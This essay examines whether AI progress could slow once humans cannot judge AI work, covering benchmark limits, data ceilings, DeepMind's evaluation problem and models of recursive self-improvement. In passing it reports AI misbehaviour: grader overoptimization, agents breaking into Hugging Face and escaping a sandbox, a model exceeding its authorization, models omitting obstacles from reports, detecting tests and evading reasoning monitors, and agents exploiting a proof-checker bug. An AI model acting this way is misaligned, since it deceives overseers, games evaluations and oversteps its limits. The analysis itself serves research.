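Some users also think that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at satisfying graders than at helping them. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds it very intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, and "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". He says most of the feedback he has seen is negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has conceded that the company has more work to do to make the new models nice to work with. Overoptimization against AI judges would be expected to produce complaints like these. But users' reactions to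 a new model are weak evidence, and they can't show which part of its training caused the behavior.

The evidence on professional work therefore supports a lag more strongly than a widening gap. AISI and Epoch used different kinds of evidence, and each found models falling short at one point in time. To show that the gap is growing, someone would have to repeat a test like Epoch's on several generations of models, using the same standard each time.

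### When better work gets no higher score

Measured performance can also plateau because the people measuring it can no longer judge the work. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess as an example. In 1970, grandmasters could have ranked chess programs by grading their moves, and this would have worked for decades. It would have started to fail by the late 1990s, because the best programs were winning with moves that grandmasters thought were wrong, and a decade later the grades would have been meaningless.

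Chess programs can settle the matter by playing one another, but medical diagnosis has no such contest. Suppose a panel of experts decides whether each of many scans shows cancer and is right 90% of the time, and a benchmark treats the panel's verdicts as the right answers. If a model is right with probability $a$ and its mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, it will agree with the panel on a share

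$$0.9\,a + 0.1\,(1-a)$$

of the scans, since the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. Three models would then score as follows:

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel, including its mistakes | 90% | 100% |
| Makes as many mistakes as the panel, but on different scans | 90% | 82% |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 90% |

A hospital that replaced the first model with the third would see the score fall by ten points as the mistakes disappeared.

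Manheim argues that developers can keep improving models even after they can no longer measure the improvement. This is possible, but it depends on where the reward comes from. If a developer also trains on the panel's verdicts, the reward will push the third model back towards the first. Superhuman skill can grow unnoticed only if it comes from another source, such as generalization from other tasks or rewards based on what happened to the patients.

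Later results can show that a model has improved even when doctors cannot judge its work at the time. If a model finds cancers that no doctor can see, some of those cancers will become visible within a year or so. Manheim doubts that anyone would go back and check. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check, because doctors may reject one that looks wrong, and then nobody learns whether it would have worked.

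Ranking models against one another doesn't fully solve the problem either. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra gained about 90 Elo points on long knowledge-work assignments. On the chess scale, a lead of that size means winning about 63% of the time. But a grader has to decide which of two business reports is better, and once both are too advanced for the grader to judge, the ratings may stop rising or start to reflect something else, such as polish.

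Even exact scores leave some doubt, because they can depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra's headline score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, was 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the model got this score with special software and scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. A chart that mixed the two setups could show a rise or fall of 37 points with no change in the model.

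People may also see a plateau because they ask for things that older models already did well. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. For most everyday purposes, he thinks it won't be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier and more widely used model. Someone who uses both models only for everyday tasks, such as planning dinners, would reasonably conclude that AI had stopped improving.

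### Pauses that developers chose

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their work, but for a different reason from the one in the slowdown argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI responded by slowing its frontier development in August. The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's September pause after the sandbox escape and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks followed.

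OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Live Science likewise attributes the decision to safety concerns.

Training won't improve a model if the reward is missing. In these cases, however, OpenAI and Anthropic expected the training to work, but stopped or delayed it because they couldn't vouch for how the resulting systems would behave. Both could start again, and OpenAI did. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests of professional and scientific work.

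The pauses were also too short to show up clearly in the overall trend. At 14 points a year, two weeks without progress would leave Epoch's index about half a point lower than it would otherwise be, and six weeks about 1.6 points lower. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A longer pause would be visible, but anyone who saw only the scores could easily mistake it for a technical limit.

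Limits on human judgment still played a part, because people have to decide whether a system is safe to train further or release. Altman said in August that he expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress", according to The Innermost Loop (2026), a newsletter. If he is right, progress could slow even in fields such as mathematics, where programs can reward the work, because people can't assess how AI systems behave.

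Assessing whether models behave as intended isn't getting easier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the safety report OpenAI published with its November models. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

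## How large a slowdown forecasters expect

Measured trends don't yet show a slowdown, so forecasters who estimate its size are mostly thinking of a later period, when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Each improvement would then make the AI researchers better, and progress could become much faster. But people could give these systems fewer examples of work better than their own, and would find it harder to tell whether a new system was an improvement.

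Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, published on 8 September 2026, gives one of the few explicit estimates. Forethought expects the loss of useful human data to slow a software intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if this made the explosion take more than twice as long.

### The model behind the estimate

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. Better software would make these AI researchers more capable and more numerous. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

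Which of these forces is stronger depends on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Forethought estimated that language-model software had been doubling in efficiency about every six months, meaning that developers needed half as much computing power for the same results. If research effort had doubled every 12 months (an invented figure), $r$ would be 2.

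When AI systems do the research, doubling the efficiency of software also doubles the research effort, since twice as many of them can run on the same chips. In a simple version of the model, each doubling then takes

$$2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. With $r = 2$ that is about 0.71, so successive doublings might take 6, 4.2 and 3 months. With $r = 1$ every doubling takes equally long, and below 1 progress slows down. Forethought concluded that software had probably been improving faster than research effort had been growing, which would put $r$ above 1.

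"Software" here means nearly everything except hardware, including methods for getting good training data. A forecast that extends the past trend therefore assumes training data will keep improving about as easily as it has so far.

### From extracting data to building it

The 2026 essay questions that assumption. Its central idea is the human-quality ceiling, which is the quality of the best data that human experts and their work can supply. For example, a skilled undergraduate's worked solution is below the ceiling, and a superintelligence's would be above it.

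So far, developers have improved data by raising its quality towards the ceiling. They filter out poor internet text and increasingly pay experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training demonstrations. The startup Mechanize turns complex real-world software into training tasks in which an AI system has to rebuild the software. In both cases, the skill already existed in a person or a finished product, and the developer only had to extract it.

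Once AI systems match the best work in their training data, they can't improve further by imitating it. They could create better data by thinking about a problem for a long time, writing a better demonstration than any in the training data, and training the next system to reach that quality quickly. They could also design training tasks that teach AI to write better software than anyone has written. Forethought expects both to work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already build tasks that they can check but can't solve. The estimate therefore depends on checking remaining easier than solving above human level.

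Forethought also expects a delay when AI systems invent techniques that no person has written about. Today's models were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs involving the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. They train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever takes in, so a few AI-written papers wouldn't teach them a new design nearly as well. AI systems could write a large and varied body of examples, at some cost, or find training methods that need less data. According to the publication Transformer, Forethought's Tom Davidson expects such methods fairly soon, because human learning shows they are possible.

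Forethought thinks neither problem would stop the acceleration. For example, if going from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take 4 months without these problems, and reaching superintelligence would take 1 more, then with them the two steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total would be 7.5 months instead of 5, but the second step would still be four times as fast as the first. Forethought calls the effect of the ceiling a one-time slowdown because the pace drops once, as data quality passes the ceiling, and then stays lower by the same proportion.

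The limit of "twice as long" is Forethought's judgment, not the output of a model, and it applies only after AI can match people at AI research. Forethought thinks data problems might significantly delay reaching that point, especially if skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly. The essay is therefore compatible with a slowdown in the next few years.

### Whether the effect is small, or even reversed

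In many fields, data quality has been approaching the ceiling for years. Forethought considers it plausible that software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, and argues that if it hasn't, the ceiling probably has little effect.

A footnote describes a model in which the ceiling speeds up progress compared with the usual forecasts. In this model, data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, so developers would have met a new obstacle every year and the past trend would already include the resulting slowdown. Above the ceiling they would meet no new obstacles of this kind, so progress would accelerate more than the trend suggests and $r$ would be higher. Forethought leans towards the other model, in which the difficulty starts at the ceiling, because extracting data is so different from building it.

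If the difficulty starts only when people can no longer judge the work, developers would see smooth progress until then, however large the eventual effect. The lack of a visible slowdown is evidence of a small effect only if the difficulty rises gradually. Even then, extra spending could hide a slowdown. Mercor, a marketplace for expert labor, had reportedly reached an annual revenue rate of about $2 billion by mid-2026, though Forethought warns that such figures overstate how much expert work goes into training leading models.

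The footnote also assumes that building data gets no harder once its quality is above the ceiling, and Forethought's main argument depends on the same assumption.

### If judging gets harder with every step

Forethought reasons that developers lose the stock of human data only once. They can't use it for either the first or the second step above the ceiling, so losing it can't make the second step harder than the first. This is correct about the stock, but someone or something also has to check that the newly built data is better than the old. The argument gives no reason why checking should be equally hard at every distance above human level.

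The following figures are only an illustration. They extend Forethought's example to a third step and add a cost for building and judging data:

| Cost | Months for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 6, 1.5, 0.375 | 7.9 |
| Cost doubles with each step | 4, 2, 1 | 7 |
| Cost quadruples with each step | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| Cost grows sixfold with each step | 4, 6, 9 | 19 |

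If the cost stays constant, progress accelerates as sharply as before. If it doubles, progress still accelerates, and the three steps together take less time than with a constant cost. If it quadruples, progress no longer accelerates, and if it increases sixfold, each step takes longer than the last.

The cost has to quadruple because each step would otherwise take a quarter as long as the one before. If each step were only a fifth shorter than the last (4, 3.2 and 2.56 months), cost growth of 25% per step would end the acceleration. In the model with $r = 2$, the cost would have to grow by about 41% with each doubling of software efficiency. So judging has to deteriorate less to stop a weaker acceleration.

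*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction in more general terms. In its model, baseline productivity affects how fast research goes but not whether progress feeds on itself. A constant handicap is equivalent to lower productivity, so it only slows research, but rising difficulty can end a period in which progress feeds on itself.

Forethought treats a loss of computing power as more damaging than a loss of data. Some past improvements in algorithms worked better because developers were also training larger models. Forethought says that if algorithmic progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, the estimate of $r$ should be halved, which could prevent the explosion. In the example above, $r$ would fall from 2 to 1.

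Human data might be a lost input of the same kind. Forethought finds it plausible that better data produced a large fraction of the measured gains in algorithms. If much of that data came from a limited stock of human skill, past progress overstates what the same research effort could achieve without that stock, and $r$ would be lower. Assuming a constant handicap would then be too optimistic, even if judging got no harder.

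*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives a reason to expect judging to be a serious obstacle, at least outside AI research. It argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Learning more from each example wouldn't help without any examples. Simulations wouldn't help enough either, partly because automated researchers can't evaluate success at tasks they don't yet understand. For example, they could simulate thousands of business negotiations, but to score them they would first have to know what makes a real negotiation succeed.

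Forethought answers such worries by arguing that learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Similarly, the human brain evolved for hunting on the savanna but can learn string theory. However, each new game AlphaZero's method was applied to had an exact score. A better learning method needs fewer graded attempts, but the grades still have to be correct.

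Forethought's case is stronger for AI research itself. Companies can watch their systems do the work, study where they fail, and write tests for those failures. Much of the work also has measurable results, such as how much computing power a training run needs. AI judges may improve too, and if they improve as fast as the systems they judge, the penalty in the table wouldn't rise. The dispute about the size of the slowdown therefore depends mainly on whether judging gets harder as systems move further above human level, which nobody has measured.

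### DeepMind's evaluation problem

Researchers also have to judge which changes make a whole system better. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, revised November) calls this "the evaluation problem". Even with exact rewards for every training task, a developer might not know which of two training methods produces the more capable system overall.

Genewein and colleagues expect automated researchers to use up benchmarks quickly. At best, scores reach the maximum and can no longer be used to tell good changes from bad ones. At worst, the systems learn to exploit faults in the tests. People can't easily judge the work themselves, because superhuman systems produce solutions better than any human's, and far too many to review. Without a useful measure of improvement, AI progress could "slow down, stall, or even degenerate".

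They cite the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so at least part of this discussion is newer than the June version. They also describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on other unsolved problems. Counting accepted proofs would have made this look like a burst of mathematical progress.

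Some of the agents objected to the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it. This is some evidence that AI systems can help protect a test, but the objectors could recognize this trick. They would be less useful against a mistake they shared.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways around the evaluation problem:

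- AI systems could create new tests automatically. Two systems could compete at a game, or one could design problems that best separate strong systems from weak ones. Tests of how well a system compresses data would also work without a human judge.
- Developers could measure progress towards an open-ended goal that requires general intelligence, such as advancing science.

Nobody knows how to build a practical set of automatic tests that measures general ability. A system might win every game and compress data very well without giving better legal advice. Scientific progress is a measure closer to what people care about, but results are rare and vary a lot by chance, so researchers would wait a long time to learn whether a change had helped.

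Genewein and colleagues call an evaluation crisis that slows progress "a serious possibility", but they don't estimate how long the delay would be. They say it's hard to tell whether the bottlenecks they discuss would cause a plateau lasting years or only some friction. They consider it implausible that progress would stall exactly at human level, though they say the abstraction barrier lends that idea some support.

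### Whether AI can form new concepts

The abstraction barrier hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher. Language models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed and put into words. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts, because that takes an agent with experiences who can connect symbols to the physical world. If he is right, AI systems might become superhuman in speed and memory but still work with human ideas.

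Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

The example is less decisive than it seems, because people who knew only what was available before Newton couldn't have done it either. Physicists took centuries and made many new measurements, so a fair comparison would give the AI system time and telescopes too. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a system limited to existing text can't settle questions that require new observations.

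Genewein and colleagues suggest that, if the barrier is real, test scores may have risen recently because AI systems were mastering knowledge that people defined and can verify. Progress might not continue at the same pace beyond that knowledge. This is close to the slowdown argument, except that progress could slow for lack of new concepts rather than for lack of someone to judge the work.

New concepts also have to be tested against reality. An AI system might propose a thousand biological mechanisms in an hour, but testing them takes as long as the cells take to grow and the chemicals take to react, and researchers can't simulate complex organisms or weather accurately for long. Progress might then be limited by the speed of experiments. Genewein and colleagues see two possible ways past the barrier. Large groups of AI systems might achieve far more than any single system, even if they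 use only human concepts, and learning through interaction instead might let AI form its own concepts.

### The speed limit of real-world feedback

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects the outside world to limit the speed of AI development even without such a barrier. He debated this with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). The idea is that products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents need to encounter unusual situations in real use to learn from their failures. This takes time, and many people don't want to be test subjects while the system still makes mistakes.

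Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations. He also distinguishes how hard it is to collect data from how much harm a mistake does. A research assistant that writes a poor report wastes a reader's time, while a shopping agent can spend the user's money on the wrong thing. Developers can therefore let the research assistant learn by trial and error much more freely.

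This adds a fixed wait to each step instead of multiplying its length by a constant, as Forethought does. If each step needed three months of real-world testing, the step times above would rise from 4, 1 and 0.25 months to 7, 4 and 3.25. Progress would accelerate at first, but no step could take less than three months, however capable the AI became.

Cotra replied that skills might transfer from fields where data is plentiful. In her example, ten million practice runs on video games might cut the real cases an AI lawyer needs from ten million to 10,000. Companies could also learn a great deal by using AI in their own work. AI may seem to need endless real-world testing only because it lacks one or two abilities, such as noticing its own errors and learning from few examples. Once it reached human level at those, it could become reliable without collecting data for so long.

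Narayanan agreed that good transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. He would be most persuaded if a company developed a real-world skill almost entirely in the laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent that did such tasks reliably but too slowly and expensively to sell would also persuade him, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

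Cotra then asked about a case where AI companies gave their own systems broad authority, including to lead teams and control large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's reports that Claude leads a growing share of its AI research point in this direction, but they concern work where companies have the most data and the quickest feedback.

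Part of their disagreement is about which slowdown matters. Narayanan expects AI to affect the rest of the world gradually over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly to improve AI, and that the rest of the world will notice only when the companies apply the improved AI to other work. Both could be right about speed if AI research accelerates while progress in medicine and law remains slow because it depends on real-world results.

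### Where judging enters the forecasts

Economists have built models of AI research that could in principle include the cost of judging. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Let $A$ be the efficiency of algorithms, $\dot A$ the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ the capability of AI systems. The condition is

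$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, and is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product measures the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

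Suppose, using invented figures, that the first term is 0.5, a 1% gain in algorithms raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1%. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3, and progress accelerates. If poor judging halved the effect of algorithms on capability to 0.4, the total would be 0.9 and the acceleration would die out. The model has no separate term for judging, but the effect of algorithms on capability is one place where it could appear.

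Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate in a self-sustaining way if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure since the launch of coding agents is about 9%. At the current 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, but self-sustaining acceleration would require about 7.1 times. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be strengthening.

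The estimate uses Epoch's index, which favors checkable work, so it could miss weaker progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter for the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. They also list a lack of good data as a possible bottleneck, but note an argument that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

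*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result. It models how progress in one field helps others and how a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation that fully automates software research and automates 5% of research elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so this means only that the model predicts extremely fast growth before its assumptions break down. Bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Whether it can may depend on people's ability to judge its work, because a company can't safely hand over a task if it can't tell whether the AI does it well.

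Other forecasts start from measured trends. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's updated time-horizon data. The group's wider model also includes skill at choosing good experiments, but there is very little data on how much that skill contributes. A forecast based on trends includes any slowdown already caused by difficulty in judging AI work, and assumes it will continue at the same rate. It would miss a difficulty that begins only when AI surpasses human level.

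Forethought and DeepMind both discuss AI outgrowing human examples or tests, but only Forethought gives a numerical estimate of the delay, and that estimate covers data in general. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a larger effect from several kinds of friction combined. It expects that adding agents and computing power will lead to more wasted and repeated work, making progress closer to linear than exponential. The closest match in the illustration above is the row in which every step takes four months.
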